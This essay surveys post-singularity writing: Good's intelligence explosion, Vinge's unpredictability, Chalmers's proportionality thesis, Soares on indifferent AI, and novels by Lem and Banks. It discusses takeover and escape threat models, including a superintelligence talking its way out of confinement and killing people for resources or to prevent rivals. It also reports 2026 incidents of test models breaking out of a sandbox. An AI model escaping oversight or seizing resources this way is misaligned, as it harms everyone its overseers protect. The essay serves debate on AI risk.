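# Post-singularity scenarios: how writers depict runaway self-improvement and indifferent superintelligence, and what the depictions are used to argue

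## What post-singularity scenarios are

A post-singularity scenario describes a world in which machine intelligence has passed human intelligence. People have written such scenarios steadily since the 1960s, in novels, philosophy papers and forecasts that give dates. In the typical plot, machines become good enough at research to improve machines and far surpass the people who built them, and the fate of people then depends on what the machines happen to pursue. Writers use this plot to argue about the present, mostly about whether anyone should build such machines and how much care it would take to do so safely. These arguments depend on a few terms that writers use rather loosely.

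### The vocabulary

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and "our models must be discarded". If human scientists produced cheap energy and a cure for every disease, the world would be very rich, but this would not be a singularity because it would not involve superhuman minds. His nearest precedent was the rise of humankind. An ape that watched the first people light fires could not have predicted stock exchanges. Writers of post-singularity scenarios therefore have to describe something that is hard or impossible to foresee, a difficulty Vinge encountered as a novelist.

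Superintelligence is the kind of mind that would bring this about. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), defines it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do things no single scientist can, but it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and you cannot have a conversation with it. A single system that could argue better than the best barristers and design chips better than the best engineers would be much closer. Vinge added a distinction between a human-like mind that merely runs faster and a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand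 years of dog life.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. For example, a company might have a model rewrite the software that trains its successor. If the successor is better at this job, the company can have it do the next rewrite. The statistician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called the runaway version an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes how machines that have made themselves smarter find still more ways to improve. But if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the loop may continue for decades at an unremarkable speed without leading to an explosion.

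Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it hard if it takes days to months and soft if it takes years or decades. In a hard takeoff, a laboratory might start a training run in March and find by May that no scientist can follow what the system is doing. A soft takeoff would leave time for rival companies to catch up and for engineers to correct one generation's mistakes before building the next. Bostrom leaned towards a hard takeoff. He thought reaching human level was much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stretch might be "a matter of days rather than years". He gave little argument for this comparison, in a paper he himself called cartoonish, but it matters because nobody would get a second attempt if the passage took days.

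Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), from the news site MeriTalk, lists similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, though Meta's was partly the fault of people who had misconfigured the test. OpenAI's case clearly shows AI systems doing something their makers did not intend, but it is much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would pursue.

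Indifference is acting without regard to human welfare, as a road crew paves over an anthill without regard to the ants. It overlaps only partly with misalignment. A chess program that does what its makers wanted is aligned, but it is also indifferent because it has no regard for anyone's welfare. A household robot that cares about its owners' peace of mind and sedates them to secure it is misaligned but not indifferent.

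By late 2026 laboratory staff, forecasters and governments were all arguing in this vocabulary, which is the main reason to read the older texts closely now. Forecasters had put dates on an intelligence explosion. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a US ban on artificial superintelligence. The Common Dreams article *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban and that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement. The meaning of "superintelligence" was also shifting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, counts any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, a far lower bar than Bostrom's. According to the Los Angeles Times report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill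 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a system has to exceed human ability or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. President Trump told the United Nations that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, which would extend the term to even the simplest AI systems if officials follow the order consistently.

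### Malice, indifference and care

In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up in anger and kill nearly everyone. The *Terminator* films are the best-known modern descendants of this type of story, in which the machines are enemies and the plot is a war.

Much of the literature on AI risk rejects this picture because resentment of a master is a human motive, and a machine would need some reason to have it. Bostrom thought that attributing human psychology to a superintelligence leads to many mistakes. People are rarely willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to revolt. Its highest goal could just as well be making paperclips. The orthogonality thesis generalizes this point, holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On that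 view, hatred of people is one possible goal among a great many, and intelligence alone is no reason to expect it.

The idea of an indifferent superintelligence also drops the assumption that intelligence brings kindness. The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, granted in his reply to a list of propositions from Eliezer Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice", but complained that the rest of the proposition had too much jargon for him to know whether he agreed.

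The disagreement is mostly over whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to people or care about them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early attempt to design a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky already listed "uncaring" as a possibility separate from "malevolent". Stories about indifference take two forms. People may be in the machines' way, or the machines may ignore them and either leave or turn to something else, while human life goes on, somewhat diminished.

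Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's frequent co-author, thinks that a powerful AI indifferent to people would not leave them alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he starts from Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". He argues that an AI could burn the living world for energy. If it also took the sun's energy, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI had no use for their bodies. He adds that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival, so it would be prudent for the AI to get rid of them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people "tend to die as a side effect". That fits the argument about energy, but the argument about rivals describes deliberate killing without ill feeling, so an AI that is indifferent in this literature's sense may still watch people very closely.

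Soares says the argument depends on the AI having goals that more resources would serve better. An AI with modest goals would have much less reason to touch the biosphere, though it might still worry about rivals. He also addresses the objection that people have not wiped out horses. He answers that horse numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that horses no longer useful for work survive because some people like having them around. If the parallel holds, once people stop being useful to the machines, human survival depends on whether the machines care about people.

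Bostrom proposed making friendliness a superintelligence's top goal. He expected the system to keep that goal, because changing it would make the system less likely to achieve it. The same reasoning applies to a goal of making paperclips, which explains why he stressed getting the initial goal right. He limited the argument to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal and conceded that people may not have one. An AI that learns its behaviour from data may not have one either.

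An AI that cares about people could still produce a bad outcome. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm stop them from doing nearly anything, because nearly everything carries some risk of injury. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point more generally in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If an AI gave a tiny share of its resources to "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might keep people but edit them to its own taste, much as a kind-hearted person might edit the agonising parasites out of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares call the right kind of caring a narrow target that people could hit in principle, but they expect a rushed effort to miss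 it.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, has disputed how narrow the target is. He points out that people spend a small share of their resources on creatures too weak to bargain with them, and that AI developers train their systems on human behaviour and reward them for seeming kind. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. The two sides disagree less about whether anyone should run the risk than about what would happen to people after a takeover.

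### Four kinds of text

The same plot can appear in a novel, a thought experiment, an illustrative story inside an argument, or a scenario forecast. Each is meant to be read differently, and much confused criticism comes from treating one kind as another.

A novelist asks readers to accept some premises for as long as the book lasts, so showing that its machines are unlikely does not refute it. Plots also need conflict, and usually survivors, which tilts fiction towards outcomes that are good to read about. Non-fiction writers still borrow from novels. Vinge suggested how fast the change could be by mentioning a Greg Bear story in which it takes hours. The story gets readers to consider that speed but is no evidence for it.

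In a thought experiment, the reader accepts an artificial set-up and is meant to agree that something follows from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has every human value except a taste for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. They find this implausible, because engineers who could get that close could very likely also stop the AI from acting before they had finished. The case only has to show that leaving out one value can ruin the result, so objections should address that inference. Likewise, it is fair to predict that no company would ever tell a superintelligence to maximise paperclips, but that prediction does not answer the argument of the paperclip thought experiment.

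An illustrative story describes one concrete path to a conclusion that the author defends on other grounds, and the reader is meant to accept the conclusion without expecting events to follow that path. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of ways a half-caring AI might go wrong is of this type. They present the items as examples rather than predictions, and expect reality to be much weirder. Critics can find this irritating, because refuting a step in the story doesn't refute the argument. The defence is fair only if many other paths really do lead to the same outcome. If a reader finds the conclusion believable only while reading the story, then the story was providing support that the argument lacked.

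A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story that its authors offer as a prediction of one likely course of events. The prominent recent example is *AI 2027*, which a group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2025. Forecasters want readers to take the steps themselves seriously, and readers can check whether each one happens by its date. Every added detail makes the forecast more likely to be wrong somewhere, so forecasters tend to defend the order and pace of events more firmly than any particular month. That is reasonable up to a point, but if they would give up every specific, the forecast has become an illustrative story.

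### Three elements that can come apart

Runaway improvement, indifference and self-replication (a machine or organism making copies of itself from the materials around it) recur in these texts, often together, but they are distinct ideas. Bostrom listed the self-improvement of superintelligence, the ease of copying artificial minds and their possible lack of humanlike motives as separate points, and none of them implies another.

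Runaway improvement, indifference and self-replication can each occur without the other two. A superintelligence with a friendly top goal could keep improving itself and stay devoted to people throughout. It need not copy itself either, since Bostrom allows that efficiency might favour putting all the computing power into a single mind. Indifference alone is more familiar. Deep Blue had no regard for Garry Kasparov's feelings when it beat him in 1997, and it neither redesigned nor copied itself. A more troubling example would be an AI of fixed ability that runs a power grid for profit, with nothing in its objective about hospitals. A machine on the Moon that built copies of itself from local rock would show self-replication alone if every copy followed the same unchanging plan to put up shelters for settlers and halted when a person came near.

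Engineers could also build replicators with almost no intelligence, and there is a separate literature about the fear of these. Bostrom treated advanced nanotechnology as a separate danger from superintelligence. He thought it might arrive earlier, and that a well-made superintelligence might help people survive it.

The elements reinforce one another when they occur together. Copies of a capable AI researcher would form a large research staff and speed up improvement, and improvement gives an indifferent system more power to pursue its goals. But each of these links needs its own support. Evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research is relevant to runaway improvement but almost irrelevant to the systems' motives. Likewise, proof that microscopic replicating machines cannot work would do little to weaken the case for an indifferent superintelligence, which could use ordinary factories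 instead.

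## Good and Vinge: the intelligence explosion and the limits of prediction

The case for runaway improvement begins with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He set it out in one paragraph of a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". In 1993, Vernor Vinge accepted Good's reasoning and concluded that people could not describe the world such machines would make. That conclusion is a problem for anyone writing about what happens next. Most later scenarios rely on Good's argument but assume that people can describe at least part of that world.

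### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then argued:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
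4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument depends largely on his definition. He stipulated that the machine beats people at everything, so it has to beat them at designing machines. The argument does not cover a system that surpasses every lawyer and chess player but is mediocre at AI research. Also, a machine that could design a better one might not do so.

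Good (1962) had noticed that gap in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarking that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In the route he described to the explosion, engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby. A little more money would get them a baby Newton, which they could educate, teach how it was made and ask to design a larger and more economical machine. Good already assumed, as Bostrom later did, that the last stretch would be easy, and he gave about as little argument for it. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case he looked to specially bred men and women for the explosion, but he thought a ceiling unlikely.

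People often leave out the condition about docility when they quote Good, as Gizmodo points out. The condition is odd because Good expects the machine to tell people how to control it, so he does not ask them to work that out before they build it. That works only if the machine is already docile when they ask, and if they can tell honest advice from dishonest advice. In a 1959 lecture he had said more directly that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Yet the 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also thought it curious that people so seldom discussed the matter outside science fiction. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously," he added, in a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

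Good's dates for the first ultraintelligent machine were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to a collection of his quotations on the website organism.earth. These errors count against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but they do not refute his main argument, about what would follow once somebody had built it.

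### The premise that carries the weight

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as premises so that opponents would have to name the one they reject. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and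 said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that engineers could eventually copy the workings of a brain, and that they should be able to do deliberately what evolution did without foresight. For the second, he argued that engineers can usually extend a method that works, as they can improve almost any program. Ordinary reproduction is an exception, because it creates human-level intelligence but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

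The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by δ. If every system can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

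Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. Good gave no reason to expect one series rather than the other. It is also hard to tell which series a given set of machines follows, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and there is no agreed scale for minds beyond the human range.

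Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but it ranks products by their importance, whereas the thesis is about how intelligent the designed systems would be.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the hypothesis depends on "undersupported growth assumptions". The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while exponential hardware growth brought only linear gains on problems such as chess and protein folding. This evidence should make people less confident in the proportionality thesis, but it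 doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the gains from more hardware, while the thesis concerns what a better designer can do, possibly with the same hardware.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis. He also repeated a parody of the intelligence explosion argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone better at teaching than any existing teacher. Because teaching includes training teachers, a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Pupils' brains have limited capacity, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Anyone who believes in the intelligence explosion therefore has to explain why designing AI is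 different. The best answer is probably that engineers can rebuild the system they are improving, while teachers can't rebuild their pupils' brains.

Even if an intelligence explosion happened, it might improve fewer abilities than the scenarios suppose. Chalmers pointed out that programming ability could increase enormously without a matching increase in the ability to wage war or make peace. He thought such abilities would be correlated enough for the result to be interesting, but called the extent of the correlation an open question.

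### What Vinge added

Chalmers's argument concerns how intelligent machines might become, and it is compatible with a future that people could foresee quite well. Vinge was more interested in whether people could foresee what would happen. He also made the singularity depend less on AI. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, but so might large computer networks together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought combining people with computers was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped it would be safer, but one of his reviewers pointed out that it could create a "rather sinister elite".

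Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, that window has about four years left. Unlike many forecasters, he also described what would happen if his forecast failed. If the brain was far more powerful than most experts believed, or if designers could not cope with growing complexity, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Transistor counts kept rising long afterwards, so this sign of failure did not appear.

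Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, were the first to run into the problem of prediction. They had once been able to put incomprehensible beings millions of years in the future. As they extrapolated more carefully, they met "an opaque wall across the future" that kept getting closer. Stories about galactic empires were the first to fall beyond it, followed by stories about settling the nearby planets.

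Vinge did not think governments could prevent the singularity, even with a law like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines that imitate the human mind. He argued that every advance in automation brings so large an economic and military advantage that banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Chalmers found similar reasoning at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block human-level AI because a foreign power might then build it first. But he thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people, or the machines themselves, would lack the motivation to continue. Competition is a good reason to doubt a ban that only some countries obey, but a weaker reason to doubt one where rivals can check each other's compliance, especially if they all come to believe that the winner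 would lose control too.

Vinge believed that the winner of the race would be unable to use the machine as a tool. He said that Good had described the runaway but ignored its most disturbing consequences, because an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Nobody gains an advantage over a rival by building something they cannot use, but this view is compatible with the argument from competition if the earlier machines are profitable. A company can profit from every model up to the one that escapes its control, and may not know in advance which one that will be.

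Vinge argued against two proposals for controlling superintelligent machines. The first, from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, was to confine the machines and examine their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's time would pass in about half a minute of theirs, and before long the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would get the door open. The second proposal was to build rules into the machine, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer a version without them.

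### Fast minds and better minds

The prisoner in the house is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like a person's that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would involve a better kind of mind. A dog's mind would not become one merely by running faster, though the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired it first. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

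The distinction matters for prediction because it is mainly strong superhumanity that would make the future incomprehensible. A person who did ten thousand years of thinking in a week would produce a great deal of work, but it would be recognisably human. Vinge imagined that strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that pieces of them could split off, copy themselves and merge, so that words such as "I" and "they" would no longer refer to anything stable.

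The dog example is less persuasive as evidence that people are in the same position. A thousand years of dog life would not add up to much because dogs cannot write anything down, but people can, and their knowledge has accumulated for thousands of years with little change in the brain. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years. He would place it about as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its thinking were of no new kind. Extreme speed may therefore be enough for enormous power. It is much less clear that speed would make the being incomprehensible, since people who were not geniuses could understand a good deal of what the Manhattan Project did.

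### Two novels that work around the wall

Vinge had already faced the difficulty in his fiction. In his murder mystery *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people can shut themselves inside "bobbles", spheres in which no time passes. A few hundred of them come out to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century, and they meet some fifty million years later. None of them saw what happened. Some believe that aliens attacked or that people destroyed themselves, and others think humanity turned into something beyond their understanding. Those who entered their bobbles last have the most advanced equipment, so the reader can see that technology was speeding up before the disappearance. This lets Vinge describe the lead-up and the aftermath without describing the event itself.

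*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) uses invented physics instead. The galaxy is divided into zones, and minds and machines can work better in the zones further out. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where superhuman intelligence is impossible. Faster-than-light ships and clever automation work in the Beyond, and superintelligences called Powers live further out in the Transcend. This lets Vinge set an adventure about traders and refugees in the same galaxy as beings he can't portray. Human researchers accidentally wake a hostile Power, the Blight, but readers see it mostly through its effects on characters of roughly human ability.

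The Tines, though on a much smaller scale, are the book's best picture of a different kind of mind. They are dog-like animals that are not very bright alone, but four or more linked by sound form one person, who changes when a member dies and another joins. Vinge could describe this because the packs are about as intelligent as people, and they show fairly concretely what he meant about minds that merge and divide.

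Neither novel contains much of Good's loop, in which machines design smarter machines. Chalmers observes that the loop plays a smaller part in Vinge's fiction than one might expect, given that Vinge popularised the idea of the singularity.

### The 1998 exchange

In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to extend human life and intelligence. Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that people might be able to predict a few simple things about superintelligences, at the level that concerned them, even if a superintelligence is to a person as a person is to an insect. People usually conclude from this comparison that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, but Finney replied that insects predict people rather well. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it avoids large animals,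 which is most of what it needs to do when somebody chases it with a net. Lice and cockroaches live off people without understanding them.

Vinge joined in and made two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a while longer, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He said that this left the form of the later world completely open. He enjoyed speculating about it anyway, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he ranked his scenarios. He considered a very hard takeoff, spread across many small connected processors, the most likely. His second scenario was no singularity at all, because programmers never learned to manage complexity. Two scenarios tied for third: people amplifying their own intelligence with computers, and "Metaman", in which society and its machines gradually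 become a single organism.

Hanson, an economist, had set up the discussion in the hope that a single well-defined idea would keep it from wandering. He gave up when he read the two propositions. He thought Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but Hanson complained that they were not part of the concept and that Vinge would not defend them. The complaint is fair for the second proposition, because Vinge never said how anyone would measure understandability. It is less fair to the 1993 essay, which gave dates and a description of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky made far more definite claims on the list. He said that with a Manhattan Project and enough computing power he could build a superhuman scientist within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Hanson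 could argue with these claims, and he mostly disputed whether faster computers shorten the time it takes to improve computers.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, compared the trading civilizations of Vinge's Beyond with modern companies, which already make things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands. By that standard the singularity had happened long ago. He added that if the singularity only means that science-fiction writers can no longer imagine stories, people might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed "a modest increase in GNP". So an intelligence explosion is not necessary to make a world incomprehensible, and might not be enough.

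### Whether unpredictability undermines the scenarios

If people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, there would be no basis for comforting or frightening scenarios, or for much of Vinge's essay. He predicted that superhuman machines would escape confinement and would not be anybody's tools. He even suggested that some machines of human-level ability might do nothing but signal processing. His 1998 wording is easier to defend, since progress can become harder to understand without becoming impossible to understand. But on that version he cannot dismiss a scenario merely because it describes the later world, and has to say which of its claims go too far.

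Finney's comparison with insects supports the idea that people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour, but it does not show that they could predict the behaviour their survival depends on. Butterflies avoid large animals because, over millions of years, the ones that didn't were more likely to die. People would have no such history with the first superintelligence. Also, a butterfly that is good at dodging nets still cannot anticipate pesticide, or a developer who drains its marsh.

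Chess suggests another way to predict a more capable mind. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot guess the moves but can safely predict the result, because the beginner knows the grandmaster is trying to win. Nobody knows what an unbuilt superintelligence would be trying to do, so such a prediction has to hold for nearly any goal. The usual candidate is that the machine would want more energy and materials. Vinge could answer that this, too, is a human model to throw away. But a superhuman mind would presumably still need energy to run, so I expect this claim to hold up better than any description of the machine's politics or tastes.

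An unknowable future is not a reason for either pessimism or optimism. A pessimist may say that humans can survive only in very particular conditions, which an unpredictable change would probably destroy. An optimist may say that people came through every earlier technological upheaval, though each looked alarming. Both are making claims about which outcomes are likely, and those claims need other support.

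The objection also applies to only part of most scenarios. A forecaster who describes companies automating their research is writing about people, governments and machines that are not yet cleverer than people. Such a forecast can be wrong for the usual reasons, but Vinge's wall does not block it. The objection applies when the story continues in the same detail after the machines have far surpassed people, and reports what they decide and why, where *Marooned in Realtime* leaves a gap.

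## Golem XIV and the Culture: fictional minds that leave and minds that care

Vinge's novels mostly keep superhuman minds out of sight. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem and the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks let such minds speak, but imagined them wanting opposite things. Lem's computer loses interest in people and leaves, while Banks's machines look after people for thousands of years.

### Golem XIV

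In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents the computer Golem XIV through invented documents: a foreword, an introduction, instructions for visitors, two lectures and an afterword. In the story, the United States government funds a line of computers meant to give it a military advantage over the Soviet Union. Golem XIV becomes conscious and starts to raise its own intelligence, but it has no interest in strategy. Instead, it lectures people about evolution and their place in it, then falls silent for reasons nobody can explain.

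Golem tells its audience that living things exist to pass on the genetic code, and that each individual is only an amplifier for it. It says people are an accident of this process and flatter themselves if they think evolution has been refining them. It advises them to give up being human and become something more intelligent. In *Lem at Amazon*, a short comment on the book, Lem said he held the view about the genetic code himself and had published it three years before Richard Dawkins did. He did not share Golem's opinion that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant.

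The lecture also helps explain why Golem is so unlike the angry workers of *R.U.R.* If human drives come from a process that copied genes, a mind that did not come from that process need not have them. Golem has none of the motives of a ruler, a willing servant or an enemy, and no fixed personality that could supply them. Lem wrote that, while working on the lecture, he came to think a brain could exist without a human-style personality. Golem says that simulating a particular character would constrain its mind.

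In the instructions for newcomers, which appear on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, Lem warns that Golem has no personality or character "in any sense intuitively comprehensible to us". It may behave as if it had both, but only because it intends to, and its intentions are largely unknown. A visitor who found Golem charming would therefore learn very little about what it wanted.

Golem's indifference is also uneven. Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026) quotes a passage in which Golem is sometimes courteous, while at other times nobody can communicate with it. It makes jokes, though not of a human kind. It occasionally takes an interest in people with interdisciplinary talent, but even the greatest mathematical gift does not interest it. It has correctly predicted what some unknown young scientists would achieve. Its interest in people seems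 to be curiosity, and it does not feel responsible for them.

Lem gets past Vinge's wall by having Golem pause its own development so that it can still talk to people, knowing that further growth would end the contact. Lem can therefore portray a mind only somewhat above the human level, and he said he had wanted Golem to think about subjects just past the edge of human thought. Another military computer, Honest Annie, has already gone much further. Karolina Owczarek, in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* ("Reason liberated"), reads the book as an example of the technological singularity. The book fits Good's idea of runaway improvement better than Vinge's novels do, because Golem makes itself more intelligent.

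Half of Lem's premise holds up well. There is little reason to expect ambition or hatred in a mind that evolution did not shape, and Bostrom later made much the same point about superintelligence. But a mind without any wants would do nothing, whereas Golem keeps raising its intelligence and interrupts that work to lecture. So it wants to understand more, and perhaps for a while it wants people to understand it.

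Once Golem wants something, Soares's argument about resources applies to it, since more thinking generally takes more energy and hardware. Lem's story avoids a conflict with people because the later development of machine intelligence leads, as the critic Joseph Francavilla writes on Lem.pl, "beyond our cosmos". If such minds had to grow inside the solar system, their indifference to people could end very badly for everyone in it.

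People survive because they are not in the way of anything Golem wants. If they were, nothing in its character would protect them, given what it thinks of human emotions and the Gospels. Lem said that readers should take Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek", and he did not offer the story as a forecast.

### Why the Culture's machines stay

Banks considered the possibility that AIs would leave. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987) and the novels that followed, he described the Culture, a civilization of about thirty trillion people spread thinly through the galaxy. They live on large ships and artificial rings called Orbitals. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and many of the Orbitals. The Culture has no poverty and no laws. People live 350 to 400 years, in bodies that can switch off pain.

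In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay first posted to an internet newsgroup, Banks (1994) explained how such a society might come about. He granted that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with the people who made them, but he gave several reasons for thinking it "quite possible" that they would agree to help.

Abundance is one of them. Banks calculated that the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area and room for up to 50 billion people. Nobody needs to take a planet apart, because the comets and asteroids of an ordinary solar system usually contain enough material for at least one Orbital. People and Minds therefore need not fight over land. They do not exploit each other's labour either, since machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work.

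Banks also relied on the Culture's history, which began when ships and habitats broke away from the states and companies that owned them. In space, everyone depends on everyone else and on the machinery, and the AIs joined the struggle to survive. By the time survival became easy, cooperation was well established, and the civilization's aims became moral rather than material.

The Culture's AIs also design new AIs to want to live, experience and understand, and to enjoy their own thinking. Banks thought such minds would value variety. He asked "where is the fun in that?" about a universe full of copies of one machine, and wrote that it would bore them.

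Abundance explains why the Minds don't rob people, but not why they help them. That explanation also depends on what the Minds want. A Mind that wanted as much computing power as possible would run short of matter however many comets it had, and would start using the planets. Banks's Minds don't do this because he gave them different tastes. They think it delinquent to dismantle a planet and elegant to build from debris.

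The list of what the AIs want helps even less, because it does not include other people. Golem also wants to understand, seems to enjoy its own thinking, and finds certain people interesting. Lem had such a mind leave and Banks had it stay, so curiosity does not settle whether a mind stays. We would expect this if the orthogonality thesis is right and intelligence does not fix goals.

Banks does offer one mechanism besides taste. The Culture's method of making AIs leaves a small number with personality problems, and the Culture offers these a cooperative redesign, a smaller role or a form of exile. So high intelligence alone evidently doesn't make an AI kind in Banks's universe. But if most of the powerful minds already care about people, they can restrain the exceptions and design successors that care too, which could keep a decent majority in place for a very long time.

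Someone still had to build the first generation of AIs that cared, when there were no other AIs to correct mistakes. Banks says only that the Culture's formation was "a lot less easy and more troubled" than its later manner suggests, and that the story is too complicated to relate. He leaves out the history most worth knowing for anyone hoping to reach a future like the Culture.

### Whether the humans are pets

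The long-standing objection to the Culture is that its human citizens are the Minds' pets. Banks himself wrote that ships do not need people to run them, and that the people aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

His reply is mostly political. Any citizen can propose a referendum on anything, and each person or machine affected has one vote. The Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire. The minority who opposed the war declared themselves neutral, and many never fully rejoined, which is something pets could not do. Individuals can leave too, but they lose access to the Culture's technology, and its agents watch to make sure they don't have too great an advantage over any less advanced people they join.

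He also thought that people hate to feel useless, and that the Culture could adjust how much supervision its factories needed to suit the number of people who wanted to supervise. This seems to support the objection rather than answer it, since a thoughtful owner does much the same by hiding treats around the house for the dog to find.

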